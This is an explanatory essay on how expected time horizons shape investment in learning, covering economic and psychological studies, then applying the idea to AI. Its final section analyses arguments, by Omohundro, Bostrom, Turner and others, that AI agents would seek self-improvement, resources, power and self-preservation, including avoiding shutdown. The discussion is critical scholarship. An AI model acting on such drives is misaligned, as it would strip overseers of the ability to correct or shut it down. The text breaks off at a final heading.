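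A longer horizon can also be expressed as a lower discount rate, because a constant chance of dying reduces the value of future benefits just as impatience does. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney calculate that safer childbirth was equivalent to lowering a girl's discount rate by 0.17 percentage points. At the 7 per cent combined rate for discounting and depreciation, that makes a skill worth only about 2 per cent more to her. A 4 per cent rise in schooling is a fairly strong response to so small a change.

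The estimates are imprecise. The main result for literacy just misses the 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, though it is larger and clearer when the researchers allow for deaths from other diseases. Women aged 25 to 44, who were too old to benefit, showed no effect, as the explanation predicts. But when the researchers compared girls' gains on boys with older women's gains on older men, the estimate was slightly smaller and no longer significant. The figures for years of schooling come from a 1971 census that lacked this information for 23 per cent of people.

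Literacy among girls in the affected age groups rose by more than 14 percentage points in those seven years. Even if the estimate is right, safer childbirth explains only about one of those points. Earnings were probably not the main reward for education. Schooling could also help a woman marry a better-educated man or keep her children healthy, and a longer life gave her more years to enjoy those benefits.

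### HIV and schooling in Africa

The HIV epidemic lowered young Africans' life expectancy, so if the horizon explanation is right, they should have left school earlier. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney describe a study by Jane Fortson, who found lower school attendance in places with more HIV. She attributed this mainly to children having less time in which they could expect to benefit from education.

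The evidence is weaker than in Sri Lanka because HIV can interrupt schooling in many other ways. A child may be infected, or a parent may be ill for years before dying, which leaves the family with less money and more need of the child's help at home. Teachers also die of the disease. To isolate the effect of a shorter horizon, researchers would have to compare children who face different risks of their own but whose parents and communities are equally affected, and few data sets allow that. Fortson's finding agrees with the theory but cannot show how much of the fall in schooling came from shorter expected lives.

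### Did longer lives cause the rise in schooling?

Over the past two centuries, people in rich countries have come to live much longer and spend far more years in school. Many models of economic growth treat longer lives as a cause of the extra schooling and cite Ben-Porath for the mechanism. Hazan (2009) disputed this in *Longevity and Lifetime Labor Supply*, arguing that longer lives can raise schooling in the Ben-Porath model only if people also work more over their lifetimes.

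Hazan (2007), in *Longevity and Lifetime Labor Input*, an earlier draft, sets out the argument in a simple version of the model. A person lives for T years and then dies, does not discount the future, and chooses how long to study and how much leisure to take. Studying a little longer costs him the pay he would have earned in that time. In return, his pay rises by some percentage for every hour he works afterwards. At the best stopping point the two are equal, which gives

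1/θ′ = (T − s)(1 − l).

Here θ′ is the proportional rise in pay from one more unit of study, s is years in school and l is the share of time spent on leisure. The right-hand side is the total time he works in his life.

A one-year course that raises pay by 10 per cent takes ten further years of work to repay its cost. If the next year of study raises pay by only 8 per cent, it takes 12.5 years to repay. With such diminishing returns, people would choose to study longer only if they also expected to work more in total. So if schooling rises while lifetime work falls, this mechanism cannot explain the rise.

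Hazan then estimated how many hours American men could expect to work. Life expectancy at age 20 was about nine years higher for men born in 1940 than for men born in 1840. But the average working week fell from about 60 hours to about 40, and men retired earlier. The next table gives the estimates from the 2007 draft.

| Expected lifetime hours of work | Men born in 1840 | Men born in 1920 |
|---|---|---|
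| As expected at age 20, using what the cohort later did | Over 117,000 | Under 90,000 |
| As expected at age 5, using what the cohort later did | Nearly 108,000 | Just over 86,000 |
| As expected at age 20, if nothing changed after that year | About 125,000 | Under 95,000 |

Each method shows a fall of at least a fifth. Over roughly the same generations, the share of 17-year-olds who finished high school rose from 2 to nearly 45 per cent. Hazan concluded that the mechanism could not explain any of the increase in education.

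This conclusion is compatible with the results from Sri Lanka and the Huntington studies. Hazan accepted that a longer life would lead to more schooling if working hours and retirement stayed the same. He argued that they had changed, and that together these changes reduced the reward for schooling.

### The reply from Cervellati and Sunde

In *Life Expectancy, Schooling, and Lifetime Labor Supply*, Cervellati and Sunde (2013) replied to Hazan that a rise in lifetime working hours is neither necessary nor sufficient for longer lives to increase schooling. They argued that he derived his condition from simplifying assumptions that do not match the facts.

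The hours people work over a lifetime determine only the benefit of another year at school. Young people also give up work during that year, and they give up less when working weeks are shorter. This makes no difference in Hazan's model, because an hour of study and an hour of work are interchangeable. When people in the model take more leisure, they study for fewer hours in a school year and learn less from it.

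A made-up example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose the working week shortens from 60 hours to 40, and better survival lengthens the expected career from 40 years to 45.

| | 60-hour week | 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked in a year | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected lifetime hours | 120,000 | 90,000 |
| Cost of a school year, in hours of pay | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Gain if a school year always raises pay by 3% | 3,600 | 2,700 |
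| Gain if study hours shrink with the working week | 3,600 | 1,800 |

If a school year teaches as much as before, its gain rises from 1.2 to 1.35 times its cost, even though lifetime working hours have fallen by a quarter. The shorter working week reduces the cost and the gain by the same proportion, so the increase comes from the five extra years of work. If study hours shrink with the working week, the gain drops below the cost and people should leave school earlier, as Hazan's condition implies.

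The history of American schools favours the first case. According to figures in Hazan's own draft, the average pupil attended about 80 days in the 1869–70 school year and about 150 in 1939–40. The length of the school day may also have changed, but the amount of study in a school year probably did not fall while the working week was shrinking.

Cervellati and Sunde also objected to the assumption that everyone dies at the same age. In reality, deaths fell most among people of working age, while survival during the school years and the maximum length of life changed little. When fewer people die at 35 or 50, a student can expect to collect more of the return on her education, while the cost of staying in school is unchanged.

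They reanalysed Hazan's data for American men born between 1840 and 1930. Hours of work at the ages when people left school had fallen even more than lifetime hours, so the benefit of schooling had risen relative to its cost. They then simulated how people would respond if survival improved as much as it did between men born in 1880 and men born in 1930. The simulated people chose more schooling and fewer lifetime hours of work, because education made them richer and they spent part of the extra income on leisure. Similarly, *Life expectancy and income* (Hansen and Lønstrup, 2011) had shown in theory that longer life can make it best both to study more and to retire earlier.

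Hazan's figures still rule out the simplest explanation, that men studied longer because they would work more hours over their lives. Cervellati and Sunde show that longer lives could have increased schooling anyway, but not that they did. Part of the improvement they found in the return on schooling came from shorter hours for young workers, which may have had causes unrelated to mortality.

The Huntington estimates suggest that longer life expectancy contributed little to the recent rise in college completion in the United States. Between 1960 and 2010, the share of Americans who had completed college rose by 21.7 percentage points. Using an elasticity of about 0.4, Oster and colleagues calculated that longer life expectancy would account for only 0.49 points of that increase. An elasticity of 1.0 would raise the figure to about 1.2 points. Life expectancy explained somewhat more of the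 difference in college enrolment between countries, about 10 per cent at the lower elasticity.

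## Exploration and mental effort when little time is left

People also learn by trying things. Someone who orders an unfamiliar dish gives up a meal she knows she would enjoy, and what she learns is useful only if she comes back. *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2013) contrasts a restaurant in a foreign city, which a visitor will probably never see again, with a new one close to home. Becker made a similar point about tourists and shops. These choices are easier to study than schooling or careers because an experimenter can decide how many choices a person has left.

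In a bandit problem, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, a player chooses repeatedly between machines without knowing how much each pays on average. She exploits when she picks the machine that looks best so far, and explores when she picks another to learn more about it.

### One choice left or six

Suppose one machine always gives 60 points. There is a one-in-four chance that a second machine always gives 100 points; otherwise, it always gives nothing. A single try shows which kind it is, and the player can then go back to the first machine.

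| Choices left | Total from the known machine | Average total if she tries the unknown machine first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 25 | −35 |
| 2 | 120 | 95 | −25 |
| 4 | 240 | 235 | −5 |
| 5 | 300 | 305 | +5 |
| 6 | 360 | 375 | +15 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 1,355 | +155 |

Trying the unknown machine once loses the player 35 points on average, because it pays an average of 25 instead of 60. It also adds an average of 10 points to each later choice, since there is a one-in-four chance of earning 40 points more. The player needs at least four later choices to make up the loss, so she should explore when she has six choices left but stay with the known machine when she has only one.

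She should also explore right away. With six choices left, exploring gains her 15 points on the first choice and 5 on the second, but loses her 5 on the third. People have the same reason to study early in life.

### The Gittins index

Real machines pay unpredictable amounts, so one try rarely shows how good a machine is, and the player has to keep deciding whether to go on exploring. The mathematician John Gittins simplified this problem for cases where the choices go on indefinitely and later rewards count for steadily less. He gave each machine a number, now called the Gittins index. It is the guaranteed payment per choice that the player would find as attractive as the chance to try the machine and drop it if it disappoints. The best strategy is always to choose the machine with the highest index.

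A machine's index is higher than its expected payout when trying it could teach the player something useful. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) derive a formula for machines like the unknown one in the example. If the game has a 90 per cent chance of continuing after each choice, the unknown machine's index is about 77 points, so the player should try it even though the known machine is certain to pay 60. If the chance of continuing is 50 per cent, the index is 40 and she should not. If the game is sure to end after this choice, the index is 25, the machine's expected payout. She is indifferent when the chance of continuing is about 78 per cent. She can then expect 4.5 choices, including the present one, which matches the break-even point in the table.

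Reverdy and colleagues point out that the index is hard to compute and offers little insight into why the best strategy works. It also assumes a future without a fixed end. When the player has a set number of choices, the value of exploring falls with each one, and exact solutions quickly become impractical as problems grow. People still make such decisions all the time, so they probably rely on simpler rules.

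### One rule for learning, saving and growing up

Tannira and Bettencourt argue that exploration follows the same rule as many other decisions about time. A person should wait while the reward for waiting grows faster than she discounts the future, and take the reward when the two rates are equal. In the example, giving up 35 points brings in an average of 10 points on every later choice, a return of about 29 per cent per choice, so exploring is worthwhile if the player's discount rate per choice is lower than that.

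They also apply the rule to biology and economics. An animal should delay reproducing as long as another year of growth raises its fertility by a larger percentage than the death rate and the population's growth rate combined. If more animals die young, they should mature earlier. A household should save more if the return on capital, after depreciation, exceeds the household's discount rate. Depreciation therefore discourages saving just as impatience does, and the two rates add together, as they do in the Ben-Porath model.

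Their retirement example is an illustration rather than a test. They combine assumed wage curves with rising mortality and get retirement ages between 62 and 67, close to those in the United States. But to get this result, they have to assume a death rate of about 0.7 per cent a year at 65, whereas life tables give 1 to 1.6 per cent.

Slow growth in a reward and a high discount rate lead to the same behaviour, so when a worker turns down a course, that alone doesn't show whether she is impatient or would learn too slowly to gain much from it.

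### The Horizon Task

Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, isolated the effect of the horizon with the Horizon Task, a game that researchers have since given to language models. Players choose between two slot machines whose average payouts differ by 4 to 30 points. For the first four choices, the computer tells them which machine to play. They then make either one free choice or six.

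Researchers compare the first free choice in the short and long games. Players have the same amount of information at that point in both games, but they can use what they learn from that choice only in the long game. Each person plays both versions many times, so differences in age, ability or curiosity between people cannot explain the result.

The game measures two kinds of exploration. In some games, players must first try one machine once and the other three times. If they then choose the less familiar machine more often when they have six choices left, they are deliberately seeking information, which psychologists call directed exploration. In other games, players first try each machine twice, so neither offers more information. If they then choose the lower-paying machine more often when they have six choices left, their choices have become less consistent, which is called random exploration.

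Wilson and colleagues found that both kinds increased when people had more choices left. Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, report these averages for 82 students:

| First free choice | One choice left | Six choices left |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the less familiar machine | 51.5% | 54.9% |
| Chose the lower-paying machine | 28.8% | 35.5% |

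The increase in directed exploration was not statistically significant in this small group, and only 47 of the 82 students showed it. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence. It reanalyzed earlier studies, combining data from 1,392 people aged 10 to 74 who had played about 169,000 games, and found clear increases in both kinds of exploration.

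Directed and random exploration also seem to depend on different processes in the brain. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* (Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson, 2017) reports that using magnetic stimulation to inhibit an area at the front of the brain reduced directed exploration but not random exploration.

Sadeghiyeh and colleagues also asked the students to choose between smaller sums of money now and larger sums later. Students who discounted the future more steeply showed less directed exploration, as theory predicts. But this was mainly because steep discounters were more drawn to the uncertain machine in the short games, not because they sought less information in the long ones. There was also little reason to expect impatience to produce a link, since the money questions involved delays of a week to six months, while the later choices in a game are only moments away.

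### Is random exploration really random?

Random exploration is harder to explain than directed exploration. Correa, Griffiths and Daw (2024) note in *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning* that a perfect player would never choose at random. She would work out which machine was worth more, counting the value of the information gained, and choose it every time. Apparent randomness might therefore be a pattern that psychologists' simple models miss.

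Luo and colleagues tested this by training neural networks to predict people's choices. If people were following a hidden pattern in the long games, flexible networks should learn it and predict those games nearly as well as short ones. The networks fitted the data better overall than the standard model, but long games remained harder to predict than short ones.

| Information given to the networks | Correct predictions, one choice left | Correct predictions, six choices left |
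|---|---|---|
| Current game only | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Current game and the player's identity | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| First game each person played | 82.8% | 75.3% |
| Current game and earlier games | 78.4% | 73.0% |

The standard model had a gap of 7.5 points when fitted to everyone together and 6.1 points when fitted to each person separately. The networks had similar gaps of 8 and 6 points in the matching comparisons, so they improved on the standard model about as much in short games as in long ones. The gap was already present in the first game, so players did not need practice to become less predictable in long games.

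Within the long games, choices became more predictable as fewer remained, as expected if players explore less near the end. Even the last choice was less predictable than the single choice in a short game, though neither could inform a later choice. This difference may be due more to the method than to the players, because the network had to forecast all six choices from the first four results, apparently without seeing what the player won in between.

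Luo and colleagues conclude that random exploration is substantially random, but they acknowledge that the networks could find patterns only in the data they had. Boredom, fidgeting or where a player was looking might have predicted some of the choices that the networks could not.

Correa and colleagues suggest that part of the randomness saves mental effort. They used a computer to search for simple, successful strategies, and one it found was to add up the points from each machine and usually choose the one with the higher total. As the totals grow, the difference between them becomes clearer, so the choices become more consistent even though the rule stays the same. A player can therefore start a long game with a loose rule and still choose well later, but in a short game she has only one choice, so precision matters from the start. If this is right, people with more time ahead may behave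 less consistently partly because they don't need to be as careful, and not only because they want to learn.

### Time left in life and the wish to learn

The psychologist Laura Carstensen applied a similar idea to the whole of life. According to her socioemotional selectivity theory, people who see a long future give more weight to acquiring knowledge and meeting new people. As their time grows short, they give more weight to emotionally satisfying goals, such as being with close friends. In *Age Associated With Preference for More and Emotionally Meaningful Information*, Shavit and Carstensen (2020) explain that people achieve emotional goals as they pursue them, while the benefits of knowledge come later.

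This differs from the Ben-Porath model in that the horizon is the time a person believes she has left to live rather than the years until she retires, and she gives up enjoyment rather than pay to learn.

Researchers have tested the theory by changing how much time people imagine they have. In a typical experiment, they ask people to suppose that they will soon move far away, or that a medical advance will give them twenty more years, and then to choose between spending time with a relative and with someone new. *Focus on Opportunities or Limitations?* reports that perceived time affects which companions people prefer. But this choice measures interest in learning only indirectly. Someone about to move away may choose her sister because she will miss her, however interested she is in learning.

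Studies of illness can also help separate the effect of limited time from the effect of age. *Understanding and Addressing Older Adults' Loneliness* describes studies in which people with limited time, including younger adults with chronic illnesses, pursued emotional goals more than knowledge. Similarly, young carriers of the Huntington mutation are less likely to complete college. But chronic illness also makes people tired and more dependent on those close to them, and either could produce the same shift toward emotional goals.

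Other predictions of the theory have not held up well. It implies that people who see less time ahead should feel better emotionally and pay more attention to positive information. Chu and Carstensen (2022), in *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory*, acknowledge several studies that found neither effect, and some in which people who saw less time ahead felt worse. Bae, Jeon and Walker (2022), in *Future Time Perspective, Priority of Social Goals, and Friend Networks*, call the research on age and the theory's main ideas inconsistent.

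These failures concern emotions more than learning, which researchers have tested less often. *Emotionally Meaningful Goals in Late Adulthood* (Fung and Fung, 2024) reviewed studies published since 1992 and found that the most common measure of emotional goals was a preference for positive over negative things. That preference shows little about whether someone would take up a new subject at 70.

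Older people also stay interested in some kinds of information. Earlier researchers had found that people search for less information as they get older, and explained this as a way to save mental effort. Shavit and Carstensen asked 262 adults aged 18 to 93 to imagine choosing one of four activities and let them look up details about each. The older participants wanted more information than the younger ones, especially about how emotionally meaningful the activities would be. This fits the horizon explanation, because information that helps someone choose how to spend an afternoon is useful that same day.

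### Mental retirement

The economists Rohwedder and Willis (2009) proposed in *Mental Retirement* that a shorter working life could also affect memory and reasoning, for two reasons. Retired people may get less mental exercise because they have less to think about than they did at work. People who are still working may make less mental effort as their remaining horizon shortens, which Rohwedder and Willis called "on-the-job" retirement.

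Learning ability also falls with age for reasons other than a shorter horizon. Rohwedder and Willis describe research in which the ability to solve unfamiliar problems peaked at about 23 and then declined steadily. Someone who could solve half the problems of a given difficulty at 20 would solve only about a tenth of them at 60. Knowledge built up through education and experience peaked at about 35 and then fell very slowly. The Ben-Porath model treats learning ability as constant, so it leaves out the decline in problem-solving.

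Rohwedder and Willis used 2004 surveys from the United States, England and eleven other European countries to measure the effect of retirement on memory. Interviewers read out ten words and asked people to recall them immediately and again about five minutes later, which gave a score from 0 to 20. Among men, employment was 30 to 35 per cent lower at ages 60 to 64 than at 50 to 54 in the United States and Denmark, but 80 to 90 per cent lower in France and Austria. The difference in memory scores between these age groups was about twice as large in the countries where people retired early.

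This pattern could arise because a failing memory leads people to retire. To address this, Rohwedder and Willis used the pension ages for each country and sex to predict whether people aged 60 to 64 had retired. Those ages do not depend on how well a particular person remembers words. They estimated that not working lowered the score by about 4.7 words, when the average score was just under 10. In the published article, they wrote more cautiously that early retirement "appears to have" a substantial negative effect (Rohwedder and Willis, 2010).

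The estimate is surprisingly large, and using pension ages does not rule out every other explanation. People in countries with early pensions may also have had less schooling or worse health. Comparing two age groups within each country reduces this problem, but the main estimate compares people in their early sixties across countries without adjusting for their earlier scores. With only thirteen countries, a few such differences could change the result considerably.

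Even if retirement did lower the scores, the study cannot show that people made less effort before they retired. Rohwedder and Willis say their method measures the combined effect of both explanations and cannot separate them.

### Later studies disagree

Later studies with similar methods, by Mazzonna and Peracchi and by Bonsang and colleagues, also found that retirement harmed mental performance, according to Mosca and Wright's *Effect of Retirement on Cognition* (2018). A Dutch study by de Grip and colleagues found large negative effects on some tests but not others. Coe and colleagues used early retirement offers from American employers to estimate the effect and found none.

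Coe and Zamarro also found no effect when they looked for one at the onset of retirement in the same European survey. Rohwedder and Willis reply that retirement may take years to affect memory. Looking for an abrupt change would not be a good test of on-the-job retirement in any case, because people who cut back on mental effort in their fifties would already have lower scores when they retired.

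Mosca and Wright studied Ireland's marriage bar, a rule introduced in the 1930s and abolished in the 1970s that forced women to leave paid work when they married. Because of it, some women spent decades out of work for a reason unrelated to their mental ability. The longer women had been out of work, the more slowly they completed tests of mental speed and of switching between tasks, but the effect was small. Mosca and Wright found no sign that poorer mental performance had led women to stop work earlier. The result mostly concerns life after leaving a job, although women who expected to marry also had less reason to build up job skills before they did.

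Sato, Noguchi and Inoue (2025), in *Heterogeneity in the association between retirement and cognitive function*, reached the opposite conclusion to Rohwedder and Willis with the same kind of word test and a similar use of pension ages. They followed people in 19 countries who were working in 2014 or 2015, recorded who had retired two years later, and tested their memory two years after that. A direct comparison, adjusted for other characteristics, showed no difference between retired and working people. When the researchers used pension ages to isolate the effect of retirement, retired people recalled about 1.3 more words (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 2.4). The gains were larger for women and for people who were healthier or better off. Sato and colleagues suggest that retirement may relieve stress and leave more time for exercise and sleep. Retired people can also find new mental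 challenges, as the German early retirees who took computer courses probably did.

Their study accounted for each person's memory score from when they were still working. This makes it a better test of what happens after retirement than a comparison of different people in a single year, but it also removes most of any decline that approaching retirement had already caused. A test of on-the-job retirement would have to compare memory and mental effort among workers of the same age who face different pension ages, as the German researchers did for training.

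## The argument that almost any AI would improve itself, and the horizon it assumes

Everyone in the human studies will one day stop working or die, but the best-known argument that AI systems would improve themselves concerns systems with no such end date. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented it at a conference in March 2008 and published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). His main example was a robot that plays chess.

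### Better performance forever

Omohundro counted any system as intelligent if it chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is. Such a system could change its own software or hardware. A faster algorithm or a quicker way of learning would help with everything it did afterwards, so the system "is going to have better performance forever". Omohundro concluded that almost every sufficiently powerful system would have a strong motive for self-improvement, which here means using its own time or resources to become better at reaching its goals.

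The same permanence makes changes risky. If a system accidentally altered its goals, it would work against its present ones from then on, so Omohundro expected it to study itself carefully before making changes. He also expected barriers to self-modification to fail, because a system that could not edit its own code might build another program to do the improved computation.

Omohundro only briefly mentioned the resources that self-improvement requires, saying that a system would remove irrationalities from its reasoning "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". If the gains last forever and the agent values the distant future as much as the present, an improvement that adds one unit of output a year will eventually make up for any fixed amount of output given up to make it. But discounting or obsolescence limits what even a permanent improvement is worth. At the combined rate of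 7 per cent used for workers in the Ben-Porath model, the limit is 14.3 times the initial annual return, so an agent should turn down this improvement if it required giving up 15 units.

The argument also depends on how much of the future the goal covers. A chess robot that aims to win as many games as possible benefits from a better algorithm in every future game. A robot that aims only to win the current game also fits Omohundro's definition of an intelligent system, but it benefits only until that game ends, and not at all if the improvement takes longer than that.

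### Bostrom's version and its limits

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, because those means help with almost any goal. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

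His argument for self-preservation starts with an agent whose goal "extends some way into the future". He then argues that cognitive enhancement makes an agent more likely to achieve its goals, because better reasoning leads to better decisions. He does not repeat the condition about future goals there, but it still applies, because the better decisions come only after the enhancement.

Bostrom also gives several reasons why an agent might not want to become more intelligent. Enhancement can take time and effort, and a larger mind may need more storage and processing. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own. Some kinds of rationality bring no practical benefit. For example, someone whose beliefs break the rules of probability can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but she has little reason to correct those beliefs if she never bets.

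Bostrom's example of an animal that needs less intelligence is the sea squirt. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently. After that it has less need to process information, and it digests part of its own brain. The sea squirt has years to live when it does this, but few decisions left that a brain would improve. The value of an ability therefore depends on how long it stays useful, which may be much shorter than the animal's life.

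Bostrom argues that an agent would place a very high value on cognitive enhancement in at least one case, when its goals are nearly unbounded and it has a chance to become the first superintelligence. Being first could give it enough of an advantage to shape the future of life on Earth and beyond, a gain so large that the ordinary drawbacks of enhancement would barely matter. This reasoning does not apply to an agent with a modest goal or many equally capable rivals.

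He mentions the discount rate in a footnote about technology. Even an agent with no serious rivals might decline to develop a technology if it had a very high discount rate, because the benefits would come too late to count for much. The same reasoning applies to self-improvement whenever the effort comes before the benefits.

In another footnote, Bostrom explains why discounting does not make an agent stop investing as time passes. He imagines an agent deciding whether to launch a space probe a hundred million years from now. Discounted to today, the resources the probe would bring back are worth almost nothing, but so are the resources needed to launch it. If a launch is worthwhile now, an equally productive launch will be worthwhile then. A constant discount rate can therefore rule out investments that pay off slowly, but it does not make the agent less willing to invest as it gets older.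 An objective with a fixed end date does reduce that willingness, as a fixed retirement date does for a worker.

A goal can be small and still have no end date. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and then check again. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the agent would continue as long as checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do. To give the agent a short horizon, its designers would have to limit the period in which outcomes count, as well as the number of paperclips.

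### Four meanings of horizon

AI researchers use the word "horizon" for several different things. The table shows four of them for an imaginary agent that writes software.

| Meaning | Example | Does it limit the return on self-improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective horizon: how far into the future the outcomes that the objective counts extend | Only whether the program works by this evening | Yes |
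| Time in use: how long the system or its saved changes stay in use | Developers will replace the system in eight months | Yes |
| Training episode: the stretch of activity that training scores as one attempt | Two hours | Not directly |
| Task length: how long a task the system can complete, usually measured by the time a skilled person would need | One working day | No |

Only the objective horizon and the time in use resemble a worker's years to retirement. Once an improvement is ready, it benefits the agent until the agent goes out of use or the results no longer count toward its objective, whichever comes first. An agent whose objective covers ten years has only a week to use what it learns if its developers will delete it next week. Saved notes that will last ten years benefit an agent only for this afternoon if its objective covers nothing later.

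These two limits can be further apart for software than for people. A worker's skills leave the firm when she retires, but a later copy of an agent can use the code or notes the agent saved. This gives the agent a reason to write them only if its objective counts what the later copy achieves.

A training episode ends when the environment resets and a new attempt begins. The length of an episode doesn't by itself determine how far ahead the trained agent's objective extends. Two-hour episodes might produce an agent whose objective covers only the next two hours, or one whose objective extends much further.

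The length of the tasks an agent can complete measures its ability, not its horizon. A 64-year-old engineer may be able to run a three-year project even though she will retire in a year. Similarly, an agent may be able to complete a week's work even though its objective gives no weight to anything beyond the next hour. This is a short-horizon agent, meaning one whose objective gives little or no weight to what happens after a short period.

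### Models in which waiting is free

Several researchers have tried to express instrumental convergence mathematically. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the universe as a set of regions. At each step, an agent allocates resources to the regions and takes actions that may use up resources or produce more. The paper shows that, under fairly general conditions, the agent will gather resources even in regions whose state it does not care about.

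In the model, the value of a history depends only on its final state, so the agent loses nothing by spending a thousand steps on preparation. The researchers give the example of building solar panels, which takes a lot of energy at first but later produces more than it used. They call such an investment a "cheap lunch" because the resources spent on it are eventually recovered. But for an agent that needed the energy the same afternoon, building the panels would be a loss.

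Alexander Turner and colleagues model an agent that moves between states, collects a reward in each, and tries to maximise the discounted total, in which later rewards count for less. Turner reports in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that in a range of situations most reward functions (rules that assign a reward to each state) favour staying alive and keeping options open.

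The model uses a discount factor, written γ, instead of a discount rate. The discount factor is the share of a reward's value that remains after one step of delay, so a patient agent has a factor close to 1. An agent with a factor of 0.9 values a reward one step away at 90 per cent of the same reward received immediately.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out the main results. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

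Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the largest discounted total reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward in s, and E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves only future rewards, and the fraction in front turns their total into an average per step.

Their theorems compare the sets of possible futures that follow two choices. If the first choice's set contains a relabelled copy of the second's, the first choice leads to at least as much power under most reward functions. Under a further condition about which states the agent can reach, the first choice is also at least as likely to be the best one. "Most" refers to the ways of rearranging the rewards among the states. Both theorems hold for every discount factor that is at least 0 and less than 1.

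### An example with two doors

Impatience can still matter. The theorems are about how many reward functions favor a choice, and an agent with one particular reward function can choose differently when its discount factor changes.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to a room where it earns 6 points a step. The right door leads to a hallway where it earns nothing. The agent can stay in the hallway or enter one of two more rooms, one of which gives 10 points a step and the other 2. It cannot leave any of the three rooms once it enters.

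Going left brings a discounted total of 6/(1 − γ). Going right and then choosing the best room brings 10γ/(1 − γ), because the higher reward starts one step later, so the agent should go right only if γ is above 0.6. The next table also shows the effect of rearranging the four rewards of 10, 6, 2 and 0 among the three rooms and the hallway.

| Discount factor | Total from going left | Total from going right | Arrangements that favour right | Arrangements that favour right if the hallway always pays nothing |
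|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 58% | 33% |
| 0.55 | 13.3 | 12.2 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 60.0 | 90.0 | 75% | 67% |

When the rewards can fall anywhere, the right door is the better choice in at least half of the arrangements at every discount factor, as the theorem requires. But patience raises the share from 50 to 75 per cent.

The last column is closer to self-improvement because learning usually takes time or computing power away from the task, so the agent knows in advance that the hallway will be unrewarding. An impatient agent then prefers the left door under most or all arrangements, even though the right door leads to more options. The theorem no longer applies, because it assumes the hallway is as likely as any room to hold a high reward.

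Turner and colleagues are more cautious about what agents would do with their options. Thorstad quotes their conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others "when γ ≈ 1". This limits the conjecture to very patient agents, and they did not prove it.

### Why power is not self-improvement

In the two-door example, if every arrangement of rewards is equally likely, the hallway has a power of 9 and the left-hand room has a power of 4.5 at every discount factor. The definition of power leaves out the reward in the current state, so the step without reward in the hallway does not reduce the hallway's power. An agent can therefore correctly judge that the hallway gives it more power and still decide not to go there because of that step.

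The theorems also assume that each agent already follows the best possible policy for its reward function, so better reasoning could not improve its decisions. They show the value of being in a position with more options, but we would need a separate argument to show that an imperfect agent should spend time becoming smarter.

Self-improvement is only one route to power. An agent could gain options by acquiring money or avoiding shutdown without becoming more capable. It could also improve in a way that adds few options, such as by becoming faster at a single task. So if an agent avoids shutdown, that is weak evidence that it would invest in its own abilities.

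Thorstad gives another reason to be careful about counting options. In Turner and colleagues' example, an agent can enter either of two rooms or shut down. Shutdown is a single state it can never leave, so most reward functions favour a room. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. It can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A sensible agent would probably see all those states as much the same, so we can learn little about what it would do by counting them.

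### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes the inference that an agent would pursue something because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, he writes, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Likewise, if an agent's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, improving its own mind first would only delay the delivery.

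A common answer is that enhancement would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so this answer already assumes something about the agent's desires. His reply works well if the drawback is that the agent dislikes the process itself, but less well if it is delay. A faster agent might finish the same improvement in a minute instead of a year, and that would matter to almost any agent in a hurry.

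To test the thesis without assuming particular desires, Gallow imagines an agent whose desires are random. He draws a value for each complete way the world could turn out, independently and from distributions that are symmetric around the same average. He proves that for any two courses of action, the agent is just as likely to prefer one as the other. So random desires do not favour a plan that includes cognitive enhancement over one that does not.

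Gallow does find some tendencies, including that the agent is more likely to choose actions with predictable results. An unpredictable action can lead to many outcomes, some of which the agent likes and some of which it dislikes, so its overall value is usually close to average. A predictable action is more often very good or very bad, which gives it a better chance of being the best available. In his example with three actions, the agent picks the most predictable one 38 per cent of the time and the least predictable one 29 per cent. He thinks this may make the agent less likely to improve itself, because it cannot easily predict what it will choose once it is smarter.

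The agent also tends to choose actions that leave it more choices later. In one example, it can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when it takes one. If it has no reason to expect any prize to be better than the others, the chance that today's is its favourite is one divided by the number of prizes. The chance that it should wait is therefore 50 per cent with two prizes, 90 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with a hundred. Even if its desires are random, the agent has less reason to keep its options open as fewer choices remain.

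### The missing actions

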